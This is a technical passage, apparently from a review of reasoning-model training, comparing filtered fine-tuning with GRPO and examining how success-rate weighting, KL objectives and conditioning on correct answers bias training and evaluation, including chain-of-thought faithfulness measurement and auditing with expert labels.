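RFT usually pools all the correct traces with equal weight, so each prompt contributes in proportion to its success rate p. The average gradient of a prompt's correct traces is ∇log p, and multiplying by p gives ∇p. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that the first update on such a pool equals the gradient of plain reward divided by the overall success rate. With equal numbers of samples from the easy and hard prompts, the overall rate is 0.5, so both prompts get a weight of 2.

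Keeping only correct answers therefore doesn't determine the objective. The update follows the gradient of log p if the program averages the traces within each prompt first, and the gradient of p if it pools them all. Capping the number of traces per prompt gives a weighting between these two. With 32 samples per prompt and a cap of ten, as in ReST-EM, the hard prompt's weight on ∇p is about 2.9 times the easy one's, compared with 1 times under pooling and 9 times under per-prompt averaging.

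Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) used the same relationship in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* to explain why STaR neglects hard questions. They interpret STaR as an approximate way of maximizing p. Because ∇p = p × ∇log p, questions that the model rarely solves contribute little to the update, and the model may not learn to solve them. Their method, TRICE, aims to maximize log p instead. It stores one correct rationale for each question and trains on it again whenever a new attempt fails, so a hard question stays in training once the model has a correct rationale for it.

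Phan and colleagues compared the methods on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult reasoning tasks, using a PaLM 2 model. By the end of training, TRICE had a correct rationale for 98.8% of the training questions and STaR had one for 91.6%. Average test accuracy was 72.8% for TRICE and 62.0% for STaR. This difference probably has causes besides the objective. STaR takes only the model's most likely response to each question and then trains on the same rationales for many steps, and Phan and colleagues found that the model memorized them. They also tested a method that sampled four responses and averaged over the correct ones, which also approximates log p. It scored 64.6% on BIG-Bench Hard, but on GSM8K it scored 77.9%, compared with 74.7% for TRICE.

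### Does the choice of objective matter?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p. A model flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would maximize all of them at once, so the choice can matter only when the model can't do that or when training stops before it does. Both are common in practice, so whether the choice matters is largely an experimental question.

The experiments in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* support maximizing log p. In one, a transformer with about 3 million parameters learned to solve mazes, with a million mazes available for training. MaxRL with four samples per maze did better than training on plain reward with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. In another experiment, a 360-million-parameter language model trained on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the data. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but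 it overtook the other methods after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak.

The largest runs trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem. Across four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, its pass@k was also higher than that of both the GRPO-trained model and the original model. These results support giving hard prompts more weight, at least for small models.

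Other evidence suggests that the choice matters less. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that, in experiments removing parts of GRPO one at a time, most of GRPO's advantage came from dropping prompts with no correct responses, not from normalizing the rewards. Normalization, the step that distinguishes 2 arcsin √p from p, therefore contributed little in that setting.

Extra weight on hard prompts also makes training noisier. With eight samples, two thirds of the hard-prompt groups that contain any correct response contain exactly one, so the update from those groups depends on a single trace. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, studies a family of weights p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives plain reward and γ = 1 gives log p. The variance of the update grows with the square of the scale applied to each group, so as γ rises, the added noise eventually outweighs the benefit. The best γ depends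 on the prompts and the evaluation measure, and it can be below 1. Zheng supports this with a mathematical argument and a stylized example, but no training run.

Some methods that also aim to maximize log-likelihood do worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. They sample a reasoning trace, attach the reference answer, and train the model to give that answer after the trace. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they do worse because they train the model to give the right answer even after a trace that contradicts it, such as writing 6 after a trace that concludes there are 7 apples. However, these methods maximize a lower bound on the log-likelihood and learn from all traces, not just correct ones, so their results are weak evidence against averaging over correct responses.

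### The fixed target of one-shot filtering

Only the first update on a pool of stored traces matches plain reward. After that, the policy has changed but the traces still come from the old one. Russo shows that further updates move the policy towards a fixed target, which is the original model restricted to its correct responses:

target(y) = π_base(y) / p if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

Here π_base is the original model and p is its success rate. Suppose that on the prime-number problem, 60% of the original model's responses reach 77 by listing the primes, 30% reach it by a different method, and 10% are wrong. The target is always correct and keeps the original ratio between the methods, so it uses the first method two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time.

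Russo proves that moving exactly to this target never lowers the success rate. With a perfect verifier, it would raise a language model's success rate to 1 on every training prompt the model can solve at all. Real RFT falls short of this because it fits a limited number of samples and is tested on different problems.

Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeated success conditioning, with exact updates, converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy sometimes takes. Language models give almost every token some probability, so in practice the limit is whether the samples include a correct response.

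Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use this target to explain why reinforcement learning often makes a model's responses less varied. They compare two ways of measuring how far a policy is from the target, both based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

forward KL = Σ target(y) × log(target(y) / π(y))

reverse KL = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / target(y))

RFT on samples from the original model minimizes the forward KL to the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL to a softened version of the target. This softened version approaches the target as the penalty shrinks.

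Forward and reverse KL penalize different mistakes. A policy that always lists the primes and never uses the other method has a reverse KL of only 0.41, but its forward KL is infinite because it has dropped a correct method. A policy that keeps both methods in proportion but gets 10% of its answers wrong has a forward KL of only 0.11, but its reverse KL is infinite. RFT should therefore preserve variety but leave some errors, while reinforcement learning should remove errors but lose some variety. If developers leave out the KL penalty, as many do, nothing in the reinforcement learning objective preserves variety, because the reward is the same for every correct method.

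Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the model matches the target, so the difference between them matters only because real models don't reach it. Kruszewski and colleagues tested a family of objectives between the two on proofs in Lean, starting from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Training close to the reverse KL gave high pass@1, similar to GRPO. Training closer to the forward KL improved pass@1 less but gave the highest pass@256 of all the methods they compared. On one problem, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof in all 16 samples. Their method draws fresh samples from the current policy, so the experiment supports the KL explanation but doesn't show how one-shot RFT behaves.

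### GRPO and RFT on the same prompts

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared the two methods directly, registering hypotheses and a success criterion before any training. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the task was a synthetic counting exercise whose answer is always a single integer. In one problem, the model must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones, then keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the median, which is 652.

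The experiment had six main arms, each run with three random seeds. Both methods trained on three sets of prompts:

- Easy: 100 prompts that the original model solved at least six times out of eight.
- Mixed: 100 prompts, about a third each of easy, medium and hard.
- Curated: the 73 Mixed prompts that the model solved between one and seven times out of eight, which are the ones that would give GRPO a signal.

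For RFT, Chaudhry sampled 192 responses per prompt from the original model, kept every correct one except exact duplicates, and chose the best of nine training configurations for each set. GRPO ran for 300 steps, each with eight responses to each of eight prompts, using one existing recipe without tuning. Both methods sampled 19,200 responses on the Easy and Mixed sets. On the Curated set, GRPO sampled 19,200 and RFT sampled 14,016, although the registered plan called for equal budgets.

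The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems, first with the most likely token chosen at each step and then averaged over eight random samples. The last column is pass@64 on 100 of those problems.

| Training | Accuracy, most likely tokens | Accuracy, random samples | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| RFT, Easy | 65.9% | 53.5% | 94.0% |
| RFT, Mixed | 69.6% | 54.4% | 96.3% |
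| RFT, Curated | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| RFT, Curated, three rounds | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, Easy | 74.3% | 70.1% | 95.7% |
| GRPO, Mixed | 78.8% | 77.1% | 96.3% |
| GRPO, Curated | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |
| GRPO with random rewards, Mixed | 47.7% | 33.6% | 91.0% |
| GRPO with format rewards, Mixed | 63.7% | 60.3% | 94.0% |

GRPO led RFT by 10.9 percentage points on the Curated set (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 15.1), in the only comparison between the two that Chaudhry had registered in advance. GRPO also led by 8.4 points on the Easy set and 9.2 on the Mixed set, but these comparisons were added after the test results were known. They are still useful because they show a similar gap with equal numbers of responses.

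Most of GRPO's improvement came from hard problems. On the 100 hardest test problems, the original model scored 29.0%, the RFT models between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO models between 40.7% and 58.0%. In the Mixed set, a third of the prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 traces that RFT kept, or 7.5%. RFT made several passes over the traces it kept, while GRPO gradually stopped training on prompts it had mastered. The share of Mixed groups that gave no training signal rose from under 30% early in training to over 60% at the end.

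The imbalance in RFT's data may therefore explain part of the gap, but Chaudhry didn't test a cap on traces per prompt. A simpler fix, removing prompts with uniform results in advance, didn't work. Chaudhry predicted that RFT on the Curated set would recover most of GRPO's lead, but it scored 2.7 points lower than RFT on the Mixed set. Running the same model on a different machine changed scores by up to 2.3 points, which is close to that difference.

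Two control runs used GRPO with rewards that did not depend on correctness. Random rewards lowered accuracy to 47.7%, whereas Shao and colleagues saw gains from them in Qwen2.5-Math. Rewarding any response that stated a final answer lowered accuracy to 63.7%, but raised accuracy on random samples from 42.5% to 60.3%. That is more than any RFT run achieved, so RFT's gains on random samples may come from better formatting. Each control used only one seed.

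GRPO also made responses longer, and more of them hit the length limit and counted as wrong. Even if every cut-off RFT response were correct and every cut-off GRPO response wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate set of longer problems, GRPO led by 3.0 to 8.3 points, but its responses hit the limit so often that Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those results.

The main weakness of the comparison is the RFT baseline. One round of RFT barely changed the original model's accuracy, so the gap between the methods is almost as large as GRPO's entire gain. GRPO beat this version of RFT with one model and one type of problem, which isn't enough to conclude that it beats filtered fine-tuning in general.

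### Fresh samples and failed samples

Other studies find that filtered fine-tuning comes close to GRPO. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, RAFT, which trains only on correct responses, performed competitively with GRPO. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that, under the usual assumptions, GRPO reduces to repeated fine-tuning on filtered samples. In its experiments on GSM8K and the number puzzle Countdown, a version of this fine-tuning that used both correct and incorrect responses performed about as well as GRPO.

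These results are compatible with Chaudhry's, because the methods draw new responses from the current policy in every round. RAFT also drew from about 860,000 problems, compared with at most 100 in Chaudhry's experiment. Training on correct responses keeps following the gradient of p or log p if the samples are fresh at every step, but only moves towards the fixed target if they are stored.

Chaudhry tested part of this explanation by running RFT for three rounds on the Curated set, with new samples from the current model in the second and third. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points, about 30% of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. This share is uncertain because the run also included more training steps and the gain is close to the variation between machines. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining 7.7 points come from GRPO's 300 refreshes instead of three, its higher learning rate, its larger number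 of responses, or its use of failed ones.

What failed responses add is not obvious from the mathematics. Because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1, ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's responses. It follows that

E[reward × ∇log π(y)] = −E[(1 − reward) × ∇log π(y)]

The left side reinforces correct responses and the right side penalizes wrong ones, but on average they give the same update. With unlimited fresh samples, failed responses therefore add no information about the direction of ∇p.

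With few samples, wrong responses make the gradient estimate less noisy. If about seven of eight responses to an easy prompt are correct, the gradients of the correct ones mostly cancel out, and the rare failure is a clearer signal of what to change. Phan and colleagues use this in TRICE, which gives wrong responses more weight as the model becomes more accurate. The noise in the update then shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. Adding this step raised accuracy from 67.8% to 72.8% on BIG-Bench Hard and from 72.8% to 74.7% on GSM8K.

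Over many updates, the choice of which responses to train on can also affect the variety of a model's answers. Chaudhry describes a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues that trained on correct and incorrect responses separately. Reinforcing only correct responses raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large k, while penalizing only incorrect ones often matched GRPO. One likely reason for the drop in pass@k is that reinforcing a sampled response takes probability away from every other response, including correct ones that weren't sampled.

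### Sharpening or new solutions

If training only makes existing solutions more likely, which researchers call sharpening, pass@1 should rise while pass@k for large k stays the same or falls. Raising a prompt's success rate from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 80 percentage points to its pass@1 but only 0.1 to its pass@64, which was already 99.9%.

Chaudhry's results fit this pattern. GRPO greatly raised accuracy on random samples, while pass@64 fell slightly, within the uncertainty for 100 problems. However, the original model could already solve nearly all of these problems in 64 attempts, so the test could reveal almost no newly solved problems. RFT's pass@64 was no higher than GRPO's, so the experiment shows no sign of the greater variety that the forward-KL argument predicts.

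The average can also rise while the model loses the ability to solve some problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends counting the problems that the original model could solve and the trained model can't. These losses matter most when a developer plans to sample many responses and use a verifier to pick a correct one. In the GSM8K experiment from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, long training with plain reward or GRPO caused large drops in pass@k, while MaxRL kept pass@k above the original model's level for much of the run. The paper suggests that GRPO's rising weight on very easy prompts may contribute to sharpening, but doesn't test this in detail.

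Training can also make new problems solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the original model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, although losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. Part of the gain could be chance, because a problem with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 77% chance of producing no correct response in 256 attempts. Some of these problems would therefore look solvable on a second test even without training.

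The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to depend on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning sharpened models that had already been fine-tuned on correct solutions to the same questions. When it started directly from the same pretraining checkpoint, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper's proposed explanation is that the fine-tuned models had already seen the solutions, so reinforcement learning mostly refined them, while the models without fine-tuning had to find solutions by sampling.

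## When averages over correct answers are biased

The responses that pass a verifier are not a random sample of what a model writes, so an average over them, such as the share with sound reasoning, can differ from the same average over all responses. This difference, the selection gap, can arise even with a perfect verifier, and it matters to anyone who judges a model's reasoning from its correct solutions.

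### The size of the gap

Let A be any trait of a response, expressed as a number. For soundness, A is 1 if every step of the trace is valid and 0 otherwise. Let C be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so that P(C = 1) is the success rate p. The average of A over correct responses is E[AC] / P(C = 1), because AC equals A for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. The covariance of A and C is E[AC] − E[A] × P(C = 1). Dividing it by P(C = 1) gives the gap:

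E[A | C = 1] − E[A] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Pan and Pan (2026) derive this formula in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* and note that it needs no assumption about how the model reaches its answers.

For example, suppose a model writes 1,000 responses and an expert checks every trace:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound trace | 450 | 50 | 500 |
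| Unsound trace | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Half of all traces are sound, but 75% of those with correct answers are, a gap of 25 percentage points. The formula gives the same gap, since the covariance is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15, and 0.15 / 0.6 = 0.25.

Whether the 75% is biased depends on what it is used to estimate. It is an unbiased estimate of how sound the model's correct responses are, which is the right quantity for describing an RFT training set. As an estimate of how soundly the model reasons in general, it is 25 points too high. A positive gap is an advantage in training because the kept traces are sounder than the average trace. STaR assumes that rationales with right answers are better than those with wrong ones, which amounts to assuming that soundness and correctness have a positive covariance.

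The gap is zero if the trait and correctness have no covariance, as happens when every answer is correct. It is negative for traits that are more common in wrong responses, such as hitting the length limit. Collecting more data doesn't shrink the gap. With 600 correct responses, the standard error of the 75% figure is about 1.8 percentage points, and with 60,000 it is about 0.2. The estimate converges to 75%, while the share among all responses stays at 50%.

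The same gap also equals (1 − p) times the difference between the averages for correct and wrong responses. In the example, that is 0.4 × (75% − 12.5%) = 25 points. If those two percentages stayed the same, the gap would be 6 points at a success rate of 0.9 and 56 points at 0.1, so correct answers are least representative where the model rarely succeeds.

Reward is the extreme case because every passing response has a reward of 1. The average over passing responses is therefore 1 whatever the success rate p. This overestimates the success rate by 1 − p, which is 10 percentage points on the earlier easy prompt and 90 on the hard one. An unbiased estimate of the success rate has to include the failures in the average.

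### Difficulty and shortcuts

One source of the gap is difficulty. Suppose 80% of responses to the easy prompt and 20% of responses to the hard prompt are sound, and that within each prompt, sound responses are no more likely to be correct than unsound ones. With equal numbers of samples, half of all responses are sound. But the filter keeps nine easy responses for each hard one, so 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of the kept responses are sound. The whole 24-point gap comes from the changed mix of prompts. Computing the share of sound responses within each prompt, then averaging the two shares equally, removes the gap.

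Shortcuts can create a gap even when every prompt is equally hard. Suppose half of a model's responses contain sound reasoning and, independently, half contain a memorized answer. A response is correct if it has either. Of 100 responses, 25 have both, 25 have only sound reasoning, 25 have only a memorized answer, and 25 have neither and are wrong. Sound reasoning therefore appears in 50 of the 75 correct responses, or 67%, compared with 50% of all responses.

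The filter also creates a correlation between memory and reasoning that wasn't there before. Among correct responses, all of those without a remembered answer have sound reasoning, compared with only half of those with one. Someone who sees only the correct responses might conclude that remembering the answer makes the model reason badly. Statisticians call this collider bias, and it comes from selecting on an effect (a correct answer) that has two causes (reasoning and memory).

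The gap shrinks when the shortcut is more common. If the model remembers the answer 90% of the time, 95% of its responses are correct and 53% of those are sound, a gap of only 3 points. The filter then removes so few responses that a correct answer is almost no evidence of sound reasoning.

Collider bias can even reverse a comparison between models. In a calculated example from Pan and Pan, model A relies on its written reasoning in 45% of responses and model B in 70%. Among correct responses, the figures are 50.4% for A and 30.8% for B. The reversal depends on the extreme assumption that reasoning without a shortcut succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts. Under that assumption, 40.6% of the hypothetical models Pan and Pan compared with B produced a reversal. When they raised the success rate to 10%, only 3 of 39,999 did.

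### A measured gap on arithmetic problems

Pan and Pan also measured the gap in real models, with faithfulness as the trait. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produces the answer. Researchers often test this by changing something in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

Pan and Pan generated arithmetic problems made of linked integer operations. They first had the model try each original problem and checked whether its answer was correct. In a separate query, they gave it a version with one intermediate value replaced. A program computed the correct answer to the edited version, and the model got a faithfulness score of 1 if it gave that answer and 0 otherwise. They could therefore score every problem, including those the model had originally got wrong.

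The main run used 1,000 problems and GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu AI. The table groups the results by the number of operations the researchers could edit.

| Editable operations | Problems | Accuracy | Faithfulness, all | Faithfulness, correct only | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 75% | 92.2% | 94.2% | +2.0 |
| 2 | 104 | 66% | 75.0% | 73.9% | −1.1 |
| 3 | 232 | 56% | 37.9% | 40.8% | +2.8 |
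| 5 | 223 | 51% | 42.6% | 49.6% | +7.0 |
| 7 | 100 | 42% | 32.0% | 40.5% | +8.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 36% | 41.5% | 50.0% | +8.5 |
| 11 | 103 | 30% | 55.3% | 61.3% | +6.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | +7.4 |

Restricting the evaluation to correct answers raised the score by 7.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 10.4). Three other models from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, tested on 100 to 300 problems each, had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points. The confidence intervals for two of these three gaps include zero.

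To see how much of the gap comes from difficulty, Pan and Pan split the covariance into two parts:

Cov(A, C) = Cov(E[A | D], E[C | D]) + E[Cov(A, C | D)]

D is the number of editable operations, and a stratum is a group of problems with the same D. The first part is the covariance between strata, and the second is the average covariance within them. For GLM-5.3, the first part accounts for 42.8% of the gap (interval 26.8% to 69.1%), or 3.1 points, and the second accounts for the other 4.2 points.

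The 42.8% does not measure the causal effect of difficulty. As the table shows, faithfulness doesn't fall steadily as the number of operations rises. When Pan and Pan grouped the same problems by how far the edit moved the right answer, the share between strata was only 26.6%.

There is little evidence that shortcuts explain the rest. The problems included a suggested answer that was sometimes wrong, and the researchers' detector found no case of GLM-5.3 using it under neutral instructions, but the detector could miss a model that silently copied a correct suggestion. The test's design is a more likely explanation. The model solves the edited version as a new problem, so its faithfulness score is close to a measure of accuracy on a second, very similar problem. Two versions of one problem share features that make both easy or both hard, and the number of operations reflects only some of those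 features.

This experiment measures how filtering affects an evaluation. Pan and Pan didn't train any models, so their experiment provides no evidence about how filtered training affects faithfulness. The formula also applies to training, because it holds for any filter and any trait, and the traces that RFT keeps differ from the model's usual traces in the same way. The 7.4-point figure is specific to this experiment, since it depends on the model, the problems and how the researchers scored faithfulness.

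### The average of a mixed group

GRPO contains a filter of its own, since only mixed groups affect the update and uniform ones (all correct or all wrong) don't. Given that a group of G responses is mixed, its expected pass rate is

(p − p^G) / (1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G)

With groups of eight, the average pass rate among mixed groups is about 0.176 instead of 0.10 on the hard prompt, and about 0.824 instead of 0.90 on the easy one, a selection gap of 7.6 percentage points in each case. If a developer logs pass rates only for mixed groups, every prompt's pass rate will look closer to 50% than it is.

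Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, turn this into a theorem about advantages. They compare GRPO's advantage before division by the standard deviation, which is the reward minus the group average, with the reward minus the true success rate p. Within mixed groups, the average error is

p − E[group average | mixed]

which is negative if p is below 0.5, zero at exactly 0.5, and positive above it. In particular, correct responses to hard prompts get too little credit and wrong responses to easy prompts get too small a penalty. They conclude that models learn too little from hard prompts and too much from easy ones.

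The theorem is correct but narrower than the paper's title suggests. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, it applies only after excluding uniform groups. Over all groups, the group average is an unbiased estimate of p, and the average error in the advantage is zero. The theorem also concerns only the advantages assigned to responses, so it doesn't establish whether the update itself is biased.

### Whether dropping groups changes the update

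Some developers explicitly remove uniform groups. Dynamic sampling, introduced with a GRPO variant called DAPO, discards these groups and samples new prompts until the batch is full. In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this distorts training. They calculate that for a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 and groups of eight, dynamic sampling multiplies the average penalty for a wrong response by 1.92 but leaves the average credit for a correct one unchanged. They argue that the model then learns to avoid the wrong responses it has seen instead of building on the rare correct ones.

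The multipliers are right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The table gives the averages per sampled group on the hard prompt, without division by the standard deviation.

| Responses counted | Number per group | Average advantage | Number × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all groups | 0.80 | +0.788 | +0.63 |
| Wrong, all groups | 7.20 | −0.088 | −0.63 |
| Correct, mixed groups only | 0.80 | +0.788 | +0.63 |
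| Wrong, mixed groups only | 3.76 | −0.168 | −0.63 |

Dropping uniform groups removes almost half the wrong responses, but these all had an advantage of zero, so the total penalty stays the same. The average penalty rises because it is taken over fewer wrong responses.

The table also explains the low credit that Yang and colleagues found for correct responses. A correct response to the hard prompt gets 0.788 instead of 0.9, whether or not the program drops any groups, because its own reward is part of the group average. Including each response's own reward multiplies every advantage by 7/8 on average. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting the group average is the same as subtracting the average of the other responses and then multiplying by (G − 1)/G. Without that factor, subtracting the average of the other responses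 gives an unbiased estimate of ∇p, the gradient of the success rate. The factor is the same for every prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate cancels it.

The direction of the update follows from the average of ∇log π(y), which is ∇p / p over correct responses, as before, and −∇p / (1 − p) over wrong ones. In a group with k correct responses, GRPO's advantages add up to a weight W on the correct ones and −W on the wrong ones. The average contribution of such a group is therefore

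(W / G) × (∇p / p + ∇p / (1 − p)) = (W / G) × ∇p / (p(1 − p))

W is √(k(G − k)) with division by the standard deviation and k(G − k)/G without it. Both are zero when k is 0 or G, so removing uniform groups does not change the sum.

Dynamic sampling replaces uniform groups, whose answers are all correct or all wrong, with groups from new prompts, which makes the update larger. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) prove in *Prompts Live on an Arc* that the expected sum over the batch then equals the average update per prompt times the expected number of prompts drawn, so the direction is the same as without dynamic sampling. In a pool with equal numbers of our easy and hard prompts, 57% of groups are mixed, so the program draws about 1.76 prompts for each one it keeps, and the update grows by the same factor. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44%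 of groups of eight would be uniform, using success rates measured with Llama-3.1-8B.

*Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) describes runs that dropped uniform groups from the batch without replacing them. If a program still divides by the original number of responses, dropping these groups doesn't change the update.

Dropping these groups therefore changes the size of the average update but not its direction, with or without division by the standard deviation. Dividing does change the direction across prompts, because it replaces plain reward with the arcsine objective described earlier. The result about dropping groups holds for a single update on fresh samples, before clipping, and only if uniform groups have advantages of exactly zero. If the program subtracted a fixed estimate of p instead of the group average, the update would still make the responses in an all-wrong group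 less likely. Dropping uniform groups would then remove about 5% of the update on either of our two prompts, but less than 1% on a prompt with a success rate of 0.5, so the direction would shift slightly.

Choosing prompts by difficulty, by contrast, changes how much each prompt counts. Okonkwo and colleagues show that any such rule changes the objective. Examples include keeping only prompts with success rates between 20% and 80%, and giving hard prompts more samples, as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) does to get groups with both correct and incorrect answers more often.

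Experiments fit this account. Okonkwo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for the same number of updates with and without dynamic sampling. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 36.5% with it and 34.8% without, but dynamic sampling generated 2.94 times as many responses. When *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compared the methods at an equal number of generated tokens, dynamic sampling did worse than ordinary GRPO because some of its tokens went to groups that were discarded.

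The same paper tested a rule that, before sampling any responses, picks prompts with a predicted success rate near 50%. The rule raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in all twelve combinations of model and problem set, but it significantly improved accuracy in only four. All four were among the five combinations in which the candidate prompts were hard for the model, with an average predicted success rate below 50%.

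Gan and colleagues got better results by doubling the advantage of correct responses in groups where fewer than half were correct. On two Qwen3 models, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was about 5 points higher than with the best competing method, although they reported the best checkpoint of each run. The formula above suggests why the method works. On the hard prompt, correct responses supply 90% of the average update, since 1/p is nine times 1/(1 − p), so doubling their advantage makes the prompt's whole update about 1.9 times as large. The method therefore gives hard prompts more weight, as maximizing log p does. Yang and colleagues also report gains from reweighting advantages by difficulty. These gains support using a different objective, but they don't show that the original estimate was biased.

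### Keeping, weighting and auditing

The simplest way to avoid a selection gap is to measure the trait on all responses, including the wrong ones. Pan and Pan recommend this whenever possible. It works only if the trait has a clear meaning for wrong responses, which isn't always true. In their experiment, models answered the edited problem correctly in 38% to 51% of the cases where they had failed the original, which could reflect partly faithful reasoning or coincidence.

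If only the correct responses are available, an evaluator can weight each one by the inverse of its probability of being kept. In the difficulty example, correct responses get a weight of 1/0.9 on the easy prompt and 1/0.1 on the hard prompt. With 100 samples per prompt, 90 easy and 10 hard responses pass, and after weighting, each group counts as 100 responses. The weighted share of sound traces is then (80% + 20%) / 2 = 50%, the true value.

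Weighting works only if correctness and the trait are unrelated among responses with the same weight. Suppose all 1,000 responses in the table came from one prompt. Each correct response would get a weight of 1/0.6, and the weighted share of sound traces would still be 75%. Pan and Pan found a similar limit in practice. When they weighted GLM-5.3's correct responses by the number of operations, the gap shrank by 23% with one model of the probabilities and 34% with another. The adjusted scores, 56.4% and 55.5%, were still well above the true 50.7%.

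Weighting also can't recover kinds of response that the filter never keeps. Wrong responses never pass, so correct responses with similar features have to stand in for them. If the model never solves a prompt, there are no such responses, and no weighting can represent how it reasons there. Nor can weighting represent a type of mistake that always leads to a wrong answer. If success is merely rare, more samples help, but the few successes get very large weights, which makes the estimate noisy.

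Auditing avoids this problem by having experts check a random sample of all the responses. Because expert time is expensive, the evaluator can combine a small audit with cheap automatic ratings of everything, a method called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = (average cheap rating, all responses) + (average of expert label − cheap rating, audited responses)

The second term estimates the cheap rater's bias and removes it. Even the verifier's verdict can serve as the rating. In the table of 1,000 responses, treating every correct answer as sound gives 60%. This is 10 points too high, and the audit would, on average, correct it to 50%. In a large pool with those proportions, the standard error with 200 audited responses is 3.1 points, compared with 3.5 points for the expert labels alone. A rater that tracks soundness more closely would reduce the standard error further. A poor rater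 makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided that the expert labels are right and the audited sample is random.

In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) tested this approach on 594,690 reasoning steps from PRM800K, a collection of human judgments of solutions to MATH problems. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rated 83.1% of the steps as sound, while human labelers rated 91.3% as sound. Rating more steps would not have removed this error of 8.2 percentage points.

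They compared ways of estimating how soundness depends on features such as the type and position of a step. One was design-based supervised learning (DSL), which trains a model to predict the expert's label from the cheap rating and the step's features. For an audited step, DSL replaces the label with

prediction + (expert label − prediction) / (probability of being audited)

and it uses the prediction alone for every other step. The estimates approach the true values as the data grow if either the audit probabilities or the prediction model is right. Evaluators choose the audit probabilities themselves, so they can guarantee the first condition. With 200 expert labels, DSL's error was about a seventh of the error from using those labels alone, and it also did better than prediction-powered inference. Above about 1,000 labels, the expert labels alone caught up.

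An audit of steps contains less information than its size suggests, because steps from the same problem tend to share errors. When Murugaboopathy and colleagues accounted for this with 1,000 labels, standard errors rose by a factor of 3 to 3.5, so for those estimates the labels were equivalent to about 80 to 110 independent ones.

They also used the prompt to tell GPT-5-mini about its bias, then had it rate steps again, which cut the error in its overall rate on a test set from 7.8 to 0.9 points. But the feedback made the rater less strict, not better at telling sound steps from unsound ones, and it can overcorrect a rater that was already accurate on average.

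Developers can use audits to steer training as well as to measure it. Either way, the audit must sample from all the responses generated before filtering. An audit of only the passing responses would estimate the 75% in the first example, however carefully the experts worked. The audit can sample failed and passing responses at different rates, as long as the evaluator knows both rates and neither is zero. If the training program deletes failed responses as soon as the verifier rejects them, developers who want to audit later need to save a random sample first.

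## Reward models learned from correctness labels

A reward model trained on a verifier's outputs can replace the verifier and can also score individual steps, which an answer check can't. Its scores estimate different things depending on how the developers built the labels.

### Outcome reward models

An outcome reward model takes a prompt and a complete response and outputs a score s between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the score and the verdict c, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

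loss = −[c × log s + (1 − c) × log(1 − s)]

The model gives the same score s to responses it can't distinguish. If a fraction q of those responses pass, their average loss is −[q × log s + (1 − q) × log(1 − s)], which is lowest at s = q. With enough data drawn from all of the policy's responses, the score therefore converges to the probability that such a response passes.

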